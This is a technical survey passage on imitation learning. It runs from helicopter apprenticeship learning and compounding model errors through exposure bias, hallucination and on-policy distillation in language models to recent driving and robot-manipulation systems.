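Testing an inaccurate model on a helicopter can be dangerous, and so can collecting data for a better one. Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, report that their first crash happened when a human pilot, exploring the limits of flight, moved the control sticks through their extreme ranges. The strain broke the rotor head apart in midair.

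Abbeel and Ng showed that a demonstration can make such deliberate exploration unnecessary. In their algorithm, the learner fits a model to the expert's flights, plans the best policy it can for a known reward, and tests that policy. If the policy does worse than the expert, the learner adds the test flights to the dataset and refits the model.

The argument that this eventually works has three steps:

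1. The demonstrations make the model accurate for the expert's policy. In the model, the planned policy scores at least as well as the expert's, because the planner could have chosen the expert's policy.
2. If the planned policy does much worse in reality, the model must have overrated it. The policy must therefore have reached states and actions that the model predicts badly.
3. The failed test supplies data about those states and actions. This can happen only a limited number of times before the model is accurate wherever it matters.

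The number of tests grows at most polynomially with the number of states, or with the number of state dimensions in a linear system. The demonstrations can be poor as long as they visit the states that a good policy would visit. However, the proof assumes that the family of models contains the real system.

Abbeel, Coates and colleagues took a related approach in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (2006). They used a pilot's flights to find both the dynamics model and the reward, and produced the first autonomous flips and rolls at low speed on a real helicopter, along with two circling maneuvers called funnels.

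Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010), in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, extended this to a full airshow. They fitted a basic model to 20 minutes of flight data. During some aerobatics, its predictions of vertical acceleration were off by up to three times the acceleration of gravity. The researchers mainly blamed the model's state, which described the helicopter's motion but not the air it had stirred up.

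The researchers collected about ten demonstrations of each maneuver and usually kept the best five, rather than trying to measure the airflow. An algorithm aligned these in time and estimated the path the pilot had intended. Averaging the recordings without aligning them would have mixed different moments of the maneuver and could have produced a path that no helicopter can fly. The aligned recordings also showed where in the maneuver the basic model tended to be wrong. The researchers fitted a separate correction for each moment, weighting data from $\Delta t$ seconds earlier or later by $e^{-(\Delta t)^2/\sigma^2}$. With $\sigma = 1$ second, data from one second away count 37% as much as data from the same moment, and data from two seconds away count 2%.

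In flight, the controller planned two seconds ahead and replanned 20 times a second. The researchers could teach a new maneuver in less than an hour, and the helicopter often flew better than the pilot. The local corrections work well when the helicopter repeats a known maneuver, because the airflow at each moment is then similar to that in the demonstrations. They help less when the helicopter has to do something new.

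### How model errors grow and mislead planners

A model can make accurate one-step predictions and still be badly wrong about a long plan, because each prediction starts from the previous one. Suppose a model of a robot's position adds a new error of $\delta$ at every step and multiplies the existing error by $k$. After $n$ steps, the error is

$$\delta\,(1 + k + k^2 + \dots + k^{n-1}).$$

With $\delta = 1$ millimeter, the result depends mostly on $k$:

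| Effect on earlier errors at each step | Error after 10 steps | Error after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Shrink by 10% ($k = 0.9$) | 6.5 mm | 9.9 mm |
| Stay the same ($k = 1$) | 10 mm | 50 mm |
| Grow by 10% ($k = 1.1$) | 16 mm | 1,164 mm |

Replanning after ten steps keeps the final error at 16 millimeters instead of more than a meter, because each new plan starts from an observed position.

Abbeel and Ng use a general result, the simulation lemma, to turn prediction errors into errors in the predicted total reward. Suppose the reward is at most $R$ per step, and the model's probabilities for the next state differ from the true ones by at most $\varepsilon$ wherever the model is good. Let $\eta$ be the probability that the policy goes somewhere the model is not good during a run. The predicted total reward is then wrong by at most

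$$T^2\varepsilon R + \eta T R.$$

The first term resembles the quadratic bound for behavior cloning. At each step, a simulated run diverges from the real one with probability at most $\varepsilon$, and once they diverge, their total rewards can differ by up to $TR$. With 100 steps, $R = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\eta = 0.01$, the prediction could be off by up to 11 points out of 100.

The value of $\eta$ depends on the policy, and planning tends to increase it. Atkeson points out that a planner exploits any modeling error that makes a plan look better. Suppose the expert's route takes 10 minutes, and the model predicts this correctly. Another 20 unfamiliar routes each take 15 minutes, but the model's predictions for them have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. The chance that at least one of them appears to take less than 10 minutes is about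 97%. The planner will then choose a route that takes 50% longer than the expert's. Optimization also favors overrated policies when the reward is wrong, but here it can do so even when the reward is correct.

Recordings of a competent expert make this worse because they contain little about what happens off the expert's path. If a driver never drives on the gravel beside the road, a model may predict that gravel grips as well as asphalt and recommend a shortcut across it.

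### Collecting data under both expert and learner

To correct the model's error about gravel, the learner has to test its plans and record what happens. Engineers have long done this by hand, but Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the process can stop making progress if the family of models doesn't contain the real system. Suppose the expert provides 500 recorded transitions and the learner adds 500 in each of the next 99 rounds. The expert's data are then only 1% of the total. A simple model that can't fit both kinds of data will fit the learner's and may become inaccurate on the better path that the expert showed.

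Ross and Bagnell adapted DAgger to learn a dynamics model. In every round, half of the new transitions come from the expert or another source that covers good behavior, and half come from running the current policy. The learner fits a model to all the data so far and uses it to plan the next policy. Unlike in ordinary DAgger, the expert doesn't have to label the learner's states, because the training target is the next state, which the environment provides.

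Their theory shows what this gains. Suppose the model has an average error of $\varepsilon$ on its training data, and the planned policy visits some states and actions up to $c$ times as often as the expert does. If the data come only from the expert and the planner works perfectly, the policy's extra cost compared with the expert is at most

$$\frac{c + 1}{2}\,K\varepsilon,$$

where $K$ depends on the range of costs and on how far ahead they matter. With the balanced data, the bound for the best policy found is $K\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the average error on the mixed data. If $c = 50$ and $\varepsilon$ is the same in both cases, the bound is about 25 times lower. If the planned policy goes anywhere the expert never went, $c$ is infinite and the first bound guarantees nothing.

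The method can still fail if no available model fits the mixed data well, but that failure can be detected because the training error is high. A model trained only on the expert's data can have a low training error and still produce a terrible policy.

Ross and Bagnell tested this on a simulated helicopter, with a control program as the expert. The learner had to hover and to circle four times with the nose pointing inward. The balanced method eventually did well with all three sources of exploration data. In the two hovering tests, learning from a fixed source worked well with only one of the three. Abbeel and Ng's method, which uses the expert only in the first round, improved at first but leveled off at worse performance. In hovering, the balanced method outperformed the expert program, which didn't account for the strong disturbances and control delay in the tests.

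### Searching for corrections

SAILOR, the method that Jain and colleagues introduced in 2025, brings this approach to robots that see through cameras. It starts with an ordinary diffusion policy and learns to correct its plans. To choose an action:

1. The diffusion policy proposes the next eight actions.
2. A planner draws 256 random sets of small changes to these actions.
3. A world model, which is a forward model of a compressed version of the camera images and robot readings, predicts the outcome of each changed plan.
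4. A learned reward scores how much each predicted state resembles the expert's, and another network, the critic, estimates the reward after the plan ends.
5. The planner shifts its random changes toward the best ones, repeats the search several times, carries out the first action and starts again.

The reward comes from a discriminator trained to tell the expert's runs from the learner's. All the networks train on both kinds of runs, as Ross and Bagnell recommend on theoretical grounds. From time to time, the diffusion policy also trains on the actions corrected by the search, so the search, rather than a person, provides the labels that DAgger gets from its expert.

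Jain and colleagues tested SAILOR on 12 simulated manipulation tasks, where it consistently beat diffusion policies trained on the same demonstrations. A method that updated the diffusion policy directly from a learned reward, without a world model, didn't match SAILOR even with five times as much practice. SAILOR did worse when the researchers stopped mixing expert and learner data to train the world model, or when they skipped training it on the original policy's runs before the search began.

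They also tested whether the planner was exploiting errors in the learned models by increasing the number of sampled plans. If it were, a harder search should eventually lead to worse results, but success didn't fall even with eight times as many samples. One likely reason is that the search only makes local changes to a reasonable plan. SAILOR also uses five critics and lowers a plan's score when they disagree. These results don't show that the same search would be safe on a physical robot, where collecting practice runs is slower and failures can cause damage.

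### Learning actions from video

The internet holds far more video of people doing things than recordings of their actions. An inverse model can fill in the missing actions. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, used one at OpenAI to learn the video game Minecraft:

1. They paid people to play while software recorded the screen, keys and mouse. Their best inverse model trained on 1,962 hours of this.
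2. They collected about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video from the internet and filtered it down to about 70,000 hours of suitable play.
3. The inverse model labeled each frame with the action the player had probably taken.
4. A network with half a billion parameters learned to predict these actions by behavior cloning.

The inverse model's task is easier than the policy's because its input also includes later frames. If the view swings left in the next frame, the player moved the mouse left. A policy has to predict the movement before it happens, and the movement depends on what the player wants. On new recordings, the inverse model identified 90.6% of key presses correctly and explained 97% of the variance in mouse movements. It needed about a hundredth as much data as a cloned policy to reach the same accuracy. In a smaller test, policies improved little when the inverse model was trained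 on more than about 100 hours of labeled play. Those 100 hours cost around $2,000.

An earlier method by Torabi and colleagues trained the inverse model on the learner's own runs. Baker and colleagues explain that such a model has trouble labeling skills the learner hasn't yet performed, so they trained theirs on people's runs instead.

The cloned policy learned to chop down trees and make a crafting table, but made only 0.19 tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. After cloning more videos of the early game and then training with reinforcement learning, it made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of ten-minute games, found diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. People with the same goal did these in 57%, 15% and 12% of games. Reinforcement learning without the videos achieved almost nothing, so the labeled videos were valuable mainly as a starting point for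 reinforcement learning.

A robot policy can also use video prediction directly. A video model predicts how the scene would look as the task progresses, and an inverse model infers the actions that lead from one predicted frame to the next. Only the inverse model needs recordings of the robot's actions. But the predicted video may show something the robot can't do, such as a cup sliding into a gripper by itself, in which case the inverse model has no correct action to output. Jain and colleagues suggest also using world models trained on internet-scale data to search for corrections in a wider range of situations, but they haven't tested this.

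### Plans made of symbols

The learner doesn't need to predict every frame if a task consists of a few distinct actions. According to Schaal, early research on robot assembly divided the expert's demonstration into basic actions and spatial relationships, then passed these to a symbolic reasoning program.

Suppose someone shows a robot how to open a dishwasher, pick up a cup and put it inside. The robot could record that opening the door requires an empty hand, and that putting the cup inside requires a cup in the hand and an open door. A planning program then works backward from the goal of having the cup inside. If the door is already open, the robot skips opening it. If there are three cups on the table, it picks up each one and puts it inside, although the demonstration had only one cup.

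These plans avoid accumulating millimeters of error, but they depend on each action having its expected effect. The plan for three cups and a closed door has seven actions. If each succeeds 95% of the time, the whole plan succeeds only 70% of the time. If the robot checks each effect and can retry a failed action once, the plan's success rate rises to 98%, provided a failed action changes nothing. If a cup slips and breaks, the robot needs a rule that the demonstration didn't contain.

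### What a learner gains from knowing the dynamics

Some of the lower bounds in earlier sections no longer hold if the learner knows exactly how the world responds. Their proofs use several possible worlds that produce the same demonstrations but require different actions elsewhere. A learner that knows which world it is in can rule out policies that would fail there.

In Simchowitz and colleagues' two-coordinate example, the learner responds to an error $p$ with $ap$, and no single value of $a$ shrinks the error in both systems. The error shrinks in system A only if $a$ is between $-2.2$ and $-0.2$, and in system B only if $a$ is between $-0.05$ and $1.95$. A learner that knows the system can pick $a$ from that system's range.

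Knowing the dynamics doesn't reveal what the expert would do in an unfamiliar state, or why. This is why the worst-case error in Rajaraman and colleagues' analysis still grows as $T^{3/2}$ when the learner knows the dynamics.

A model fitted only to the expert's recordings doesn't give the same advantage, because the recordings that start with $p = 0$ fit both systems equally well. But a little data from off the expert's path can distinguish them. If $p$ is 0.01, $q$ is zero and the learner does nothing, the next value of $p$ is 0.012 in system A and $-0.0095$ in system B. Without noise, one such step is enough to identify the system.

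## Is imitation alone enough for language models, cars and robots?

In text generation, the dynamics are fully known. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as a Markov decision process in which each transition adds the chosen token to the end of the text. The process has no reward, because nothing in it measures whether an answer is true or helpful. For cars and robots, rewards are just as hard to define, and the dynamics are uncertain too. In all three fields, developers usually start with imitation and then add other kinds of training.

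### Next-token prediction as behavior cloning

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it then trains on a smaller collection of good answers from people or from another model. Both stages are normally behavior cloning with the logarithmic loss, and the expert is the person or model that wrote the text.

During this training, the model predicts each token from the writer's earlier tokens. Suppose a worked solution calculates 17 × 24 as 17 × 20 = 340 plus 17 × 4 = 68, which gives 408. The model learns to write "408" after a correct 340. When it solves the problem alone, it continues from its own tokens and may write 320 instead. If its training texts rarely show someone noticing such a slip, it will probably add 68 and answer 388. Researchers who work on text call this mismatch exposure bias, and it is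 the same covariate shift that affects a car drifting out of its lane.

### Do a model's own errors spoil the rest of its text?

*Miles v0.1* (2026), a paper on training software, reports a model whose answers to held-out problems averaged 14,070 tokens and were correct 84.0% of the time. If every token had an independent 0.1% chance of ruining the answer, only 37% of 1,000-token answers would avoid a fatal error, and fewer than one in a million 14,000-token answers would. For the model to be correct 84.0% of the time, independent fatal errors could occur only about once in 80,000 tokens. Most wrong tokens must therefore be harmless, or the model must correct them later. This doesn't show that imitation alone teaches such corrections, because models that write long chains of reasoning have often had reinforcement learning as well.

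Direct tests of exposure bias have given conflicting results. In *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had models continue texts that began with either human writing or the model's own writing. If errors built up, the continuations of human writing should have been much better. They weren't, and the researchers concluded that the models could recover from their own mistakes. In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) used the theory of imitation learning to measure the buildup of errors. They found that errors did accumulate and made the text worse, and that the usual test on held-out human text failed to reveal this.

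Whether imitation is enough for a language model probably depends on the type of text. A model can easily recover from an odd sentence in a story, but a single wrong step can ruin a proof. The bracket-completion experiments by Foster and colleagues suggest that length alone isn't the problem when the model can imitate its expert closely.

Sometimes a model continues from a mistake that it could have identified. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions that the models often answered wrongly and then justified with false claims. For example, a model might answer that a prime number isn't prime, then give false factors for it. When the researchers presented the false claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%.

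In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder attributes this kind of behavior in early chatbots to the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described. People usually have a reason for writing a firm "no", so a model that imitates them treats its own "no" as evidence, even if it was a guess.

### Imitating answers the model doesn't know

Fine-tuning can also teach a model to make things up. Suppose the training answers give the birth years of little-known painters, and the writer looked up each one. From the painter's name, the model can only narrow the year down to a range of 50 years. The logarithmic loss is lowest if the model gives each of those years a probability of 2% and gives "I don't know" almost none, because the writer never used that answer. The model will then state a definite year and be wrong 98% of the time. It has learned to imitate the form of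 the answers, but it doesn't have the information the writer had.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted factual questions by whether a model could already answer them, then fine-tuned it on sets with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the ones it already knew. It also gave more wrong answers about facts it had known before, in proportion to the number of unknown examples it had learned. Stopping the training early avoided most of this increase.

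In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that a fine-tuned model's responses to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the responses paired with unfamiliar questions in its training examples. Changing those training responses to "I don't know" taught the model to say that it didn't know. But the right response depends on what the model knows, not on what the expert knows. Ordinary recordings of an expert don't contain this information, so someone has to test the model before writing the examples.

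Vedder argues that reinforcement learning has mostly eliminated such guessing, though the essay reports no experiments of its own. The effect should depend on how answers are scored. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and "I don't know" earns 0, guessing the painter's birth year earns −0.96 on average, so the model should admit that it doesn't know. If wrong answers earn 0, guessing earns 0.02 on average, which is better than admitting ignorance. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that most of the common tests use the second kind of scoring and so encourage guessing.

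### A teacher that grades the student's own text

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The student usually learns from texts that the teacher wrote. *On-Policy Distillation*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. It also cites a finding by Gudibande and colleagues that students can pick up a teacher's style and confidence without its accuracy.

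On-policy distillation uses the student's own texts instead, which removes the mismatch between training and use, as *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) explains. The version that Thinking Machines uses has four steps:

1. The student writes an answer.
2. The teacher processes the same answer and calculates the probability that it would have given each token.
3. Each token gets a penalty of $\log \pi_{\text{student}} - \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}$.
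4. An update makes tokens with high penalties less likely and tokens with negative penalties more likely.

If the student gives a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 1%, the penalty is $\log 50 \approx 3.9$. If the teacher gives it 60%, the penalty is about −0.18, which slightly encourages the token. The average penalty over the student's choices is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the student's distribution to the teacher's.

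In one example, the student had to work out how many ice cubes remained in a hot frying pan and treated the question as pure arithmetic. The highest penalties fell on the words that began the wrong line of reasoning. The final answer received almost no penalty because it was easy to predict from the reasoning before it. Ordinary reinforcement learning would have shown only that the answer was wrong, not where the mistake was.

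Like DAgger, this method collects an expert's judgment in states the learner has reached. It is much cheaper than asking a person, because the teacher can grade an entire answer in a single pass. Thinking Machines quotes these results from the Qwen team, which trained a small model in three ways. AIME'24 is a mathematics contest, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult science questions:

| Training | AIME'24 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
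|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating a teacher's texts | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation scored higher than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the compute. Its lead on AIME'24 amounts to only about two problems, since the contest has 30. The comparison also leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, which reinforcement learning doesn't need.

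Thinking Machines repeated the experiment on a similar model. Imitating answers to 400,000 questions brought it to 60% on AIME'24, and on-policy distillation with about 77,000 more questions raised this to 70%. The company extrapolated from the earlier trend to estimate that plain imitation would have needed about 2 million questions to reach the same score. On that estimate, on-policy distillation reduced the compute needed by a factor of 9 if the teacher's answers already existed and about 30 if they still had to be generated.

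The student still needs ordinary imitation first, because the method can only adjust tokens that the student writes. If the student never begins a useful line of reasoning, the teacher cannot reinforce it. The common version also scores each token separately. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* calls this myopic, because an early token is not penalized for the problems it causes later. The alternative is to apply reinforcement learning to the penalties over the whole answer. Thinking Machines tried counting later penalties and found no improvement.

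Scoring only the token the student generated also gives a noisy estimate. Comparing the two models' probabilities for every possible token is more precise, but requires memory that grows with the answer's length times the vocabulary size. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a compromise that compares only the tokens to which the student gives the highest probabilities.

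On-policy distillation can change how a model writes without making it more accurate. In *Miles v0.1*, five training steps shortened the average answer from 14,070 tokens to 6,132, while accuracy went from 84.0% to 85.2%, a difference too small to be reliable. The teacher also limits what the student can learn, because training penalizes the student for differing from the teacher, not for answering incorrectly. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit if a program can check the answers, and Vedder reports that it now accounts for most of the computing used to train language models.

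### Cars

Driving companies can record enormous numbers of demonstrations, but few show dangerous situations because competent drivers rarely get into them. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal et al., 2018) trained on 30 million examples, equal to about 60 days of continuous driving, but plain imitation still couldn't handle complex situations. The researchers added artificially disturbed examples and losses that penalized collisions and leaving the road.

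Waymo went further in *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), which trained policies on more than 100,000 miles of city driving. The researchers combined imitation with practice in a simulator, using an objective of roughly this form:

$$\max_\pi \;\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\text{reward}] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{D}[\log \pi(a \mid s)].$$

The reward is simple and mainly discourages collisions and driving off the road. The second term is the usual imitation objective on the recorded data $D$, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The reward isn't enough by itself because a car that never moved could avoid most collisions and would never leave the road, so the policy must also learn normal driving from the recordings.

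Lu and colleagues grouped their test situations by how likely a collision was. Imitation alone did well in easy situations, which the recordings covered thoroughly. In the hardest group, adding reinforcement learning reduced failures by more than 38%. This reduction was measured in simulation, so it doesn't give an accident rate on real roads.

More recent systems also combine the two. In *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo describes a large model that supports the driving policy, a simulator and a critic that evaluates driving. Waymo trains the policy in the simulator by reinforcement learning, using the critic's judgments as feedback. The critic also searches recordings of Waymo's driverless cars for poor decisions, and the company generates better alternatives to use as training data. It then uses large teacher models to train smaller models that can run in a car.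 Waymo doesn't report how the cars would perform if it left out any of these stages, so we can't tell from its safety record how much reinforcement learning contributes.

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving model that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. The model learns first from demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning improved the quality of its reasoning by 45%, as graded by another model, and made its actions 37% more consistent with that reasoning. Both improvements could help people understand the model's mistakes, but neither figure measures safety.

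### Robot models that follow instructions

*How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces the current wave of vision-language-action models to RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023. Google took a language model that could process images and trained it to output robot actions directly. The aim is to reuse what the model has learned from the internet. A robot's demonstrations may not include a toy dinosaur, but the model's internet training data probably included pictures of one.

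The company Physical Intelligence builds some of the best-known models of this kind. Its π0.6 combines a 4-billion-parameter language model with an 860-million-parameter network that produces the movements. The language model first writes out the next step of the task, such as picking up a coffee cup. The smaller network then uses flow matching to generate a chunk of joint and gripper commands, at 50 commands per second. The model learns its movements mainly by behavior cloning.

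More demonstrations help a robot most when they add new places and objects. For *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), Lin, Hu and colleagues collected over 40,000 demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 tests on physical robots. Performance in new places and with new objects improved roughly as a power law in the number of places and objects in the training data. This means each doubling of that number brings a similar proportional improvement, so each further gain takes more new places and objects than the last. Beyond a certain number of demonstrations per place or object, adding more made almost no difference. With varied data that four people collected in one afternoon, the robot succeeded about 90% of the time in new places on each of two tasks.

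These tasks were fairly short, and each had its own policy. Companies are now looking for variety on a much larger scale. In August, Dyna Robotics (2026) announced a model pretrained on over 1 million hours of first-person video of people, and called the result the first true scaling law in robotics. The company's press release is weaker evidence than Lin and colleagues' tests, which measured success on physical robots.

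Developers often choose new demonstrations by looking at failures. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026) describes the same cycle at many partner companies: collect demonstrations, train a model, test it on the robot and use its failures to decide what to record next. Robots failed, for example, on clothes that were inside out and ingredients that wouldn't stay in a scoop. One partner spent four days on this cycle before its robot could smooth the edges of parts for its own assembly. Videos of the robots succeeding don't show how often they fail.

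### Learning from corrections and practice

*π\*0.6* (2025) measures what practice adds to imitation. It describes Recap, a method Physical Intelligence used to improve π0.6 on tasks such as folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. The robot first learns from demonstrations and then attempts the task. In some runs, a person takes over to correct mistakes, much as in HG-DAgger. People also label each run as a success or a failure.

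The corrections weren't enough by themselves. According to the paper, taking over from a running robot is disruptive, even experts vary in how well they do it, and corrections don't help with subtler qualities such as speed. Recap therefore also learns from the robot's own attempts:

1. A second network, the value function, learns to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty if the run will fail.
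2. Changes in this prediction show which actions helped. Suppose it falls from 400 steps to 320 over a period of 50 steps. The robot has gained 30 steps more than expected, so its actions have an advantage of +30. If the prediction falls only to 370, the advantage is −20.
3. Every action in the data gets the label "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", depending on whether its advantage exceeds a threshold. Human corrections always get the positive label.
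4. The policy learns to imitate all the actions, with the label as part of its input. When the robot works, the label is always positive.

The policy thus still learns by supervised prediction of actions, but it can tell its good attempts from its bad ones. Physical Intelligence tested repeated practice on three tasks:

| Task | Practice runs per round | Result after two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 without corrections | Over 90% success, 50% more items per hour |
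| Assembling boxes | 600 without corrections, 360 with them | About 90% success at folding and at labeling, twice as many boxes per hour |
| Folding one T-shirt with the collar up | 600 without corrections | 97% success |

The last task started from a position in which the earlier policy often folded the shirt the wrong way. The robot learned to avoid this mistake without any new demonstrations. In the main tests, practice cut failures roughly in half on the two hardest tasks, espresso and varied laundry, and more than doubled successes per hour. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except varied laundry, where the researchers tested button-up shirts, one of the most difficult items.

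How the policy used the practice data also mattered. On the T-shirts and shorts, two established reinforcement learning methods trained on the same data completed far fewer items per hour. One had a reasonable success rate but worked slowly.

Recap still needs people to judge the runs, make corrections and reset the scene. A 90% success rate also leaves them a lot of work, since a robot that attempts 100 boxes a day would fail on about ten.

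### Imitating the robots that practiced

Each π\*0.6 model specialized in one task. In April 2026, *π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, presented a single model that matched these specialists on laundry, espresso and boxes, and completed more items per hour on varied laundry and boxes. It learned these tasks by imitation, without reinforcement learning of its own, from a mixture of human demonstrations, videos of people and runs by earlier robot policies, including the specialists' runs and many failed attempts.

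Imitating all of this equally would have taught the model to behave like an average of good and bad runs. Each run was therefore labeled with its length, its quality on a scale from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. In use, the instruction can specify a fast, high-quality run. When Ai and colleagues removed either the labels or the robots' own runs from training, performance fell on all four tasks.

π0.7 therefore shows that imitation can be enough to copy the benefits of reinforcement learning, but not that it can replace reinforcement learning. The specialists first had to discover the faster and more reliable behavior through practice. Once they had, their runs became demonstrations from a better expert.

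The variety of the data also helped the model in new situations. π0.7 folded shirts successfully 80% of the time on a robot with two large industrial arms, although Physical Intelligence had no recordings of that robot folding laundry. Ten experienced operators, who had folded shirts with a smaller robot but never with this one, succeeded 80.6% of the time. The operators completed slightly more of the task on average, 90.9% compared with 85.6%, and they would probably have improved with practice.

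Ai and colleagues also tested whether π0.7 followed instructions that contradicted its training data, in which robots always put trash in the trash bin and dishes in a separate bin. Earlier models tended to do the same even when told to swap them, a form of causal confusion. π0.7 was much better at following the swapped instruction. In another task, returning food from a microwave to a refrigerator, it needed generated images of the next goal as well as the written instruction.

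New tasks remain harder. In Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the robot tried to put a sweet potato into an air fryer and completed only part of the task after several false starts. It did much better when a person gave it spoken instructions for each step. The researchers then trained another model to give these instructions, so the robot could do the task without the person or new recordings of arm movements.

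Vedder, a coauthor of π0.7, doubts that demonstrations and corrections will be enough for general-purpose robots, because people can't keep correcting a robot on every new task until it is reliable. Vedder proposes building simulations of real scenes, having robots practice in them by reinforcement learning and transferring what they learn to physical robots. Docca (2026), in *Practice Makes Precise*, reports that researchers at the November 2026 Conference on Robot Learning were also using simulation to teach robots to align gears, connect cables and assemble small parts. Simulation had already worked well for walking, but these tasks depend on small details of contact that are harder to simulate.

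### Language models that control robots

By late 2026, the leading systems on one set of robot benchmarks were general-purpose language models rather than dedicated robot models. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 second. Both control a robot by writing code instead of predicting its joint movements directly. The ranking comes from Playground, a company that evaluates robot policies and rates them by how often they outscore each other on the same benchmark. Playground put the odds of GPT-6.2 Astra outscoring π0, the best policy in October 2024, at about 100 to 1.

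Imitation may still have contributed to this. Vedder writes that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model in the series, was pretrained on first-person video of people and recordings of people operating robots. Playground found that language models that were better at coding were usually better at controlling robots, but the two newest leading models did much better than their coding scores predicted. Playground suspects that their developers trained them specifically for robots, though its results can't confirm this.

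A highly ranked robot can still be unreliable. On the hardest tasks of one benchmark with physical robots, the top language model fully completed one in ten, and each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost $115 in computing. Playground projects that within a year the best system could complete about nine in ten of these tasks if progress continues at its pace since September 2026, but only about a quarter at the average pace of the past two years.
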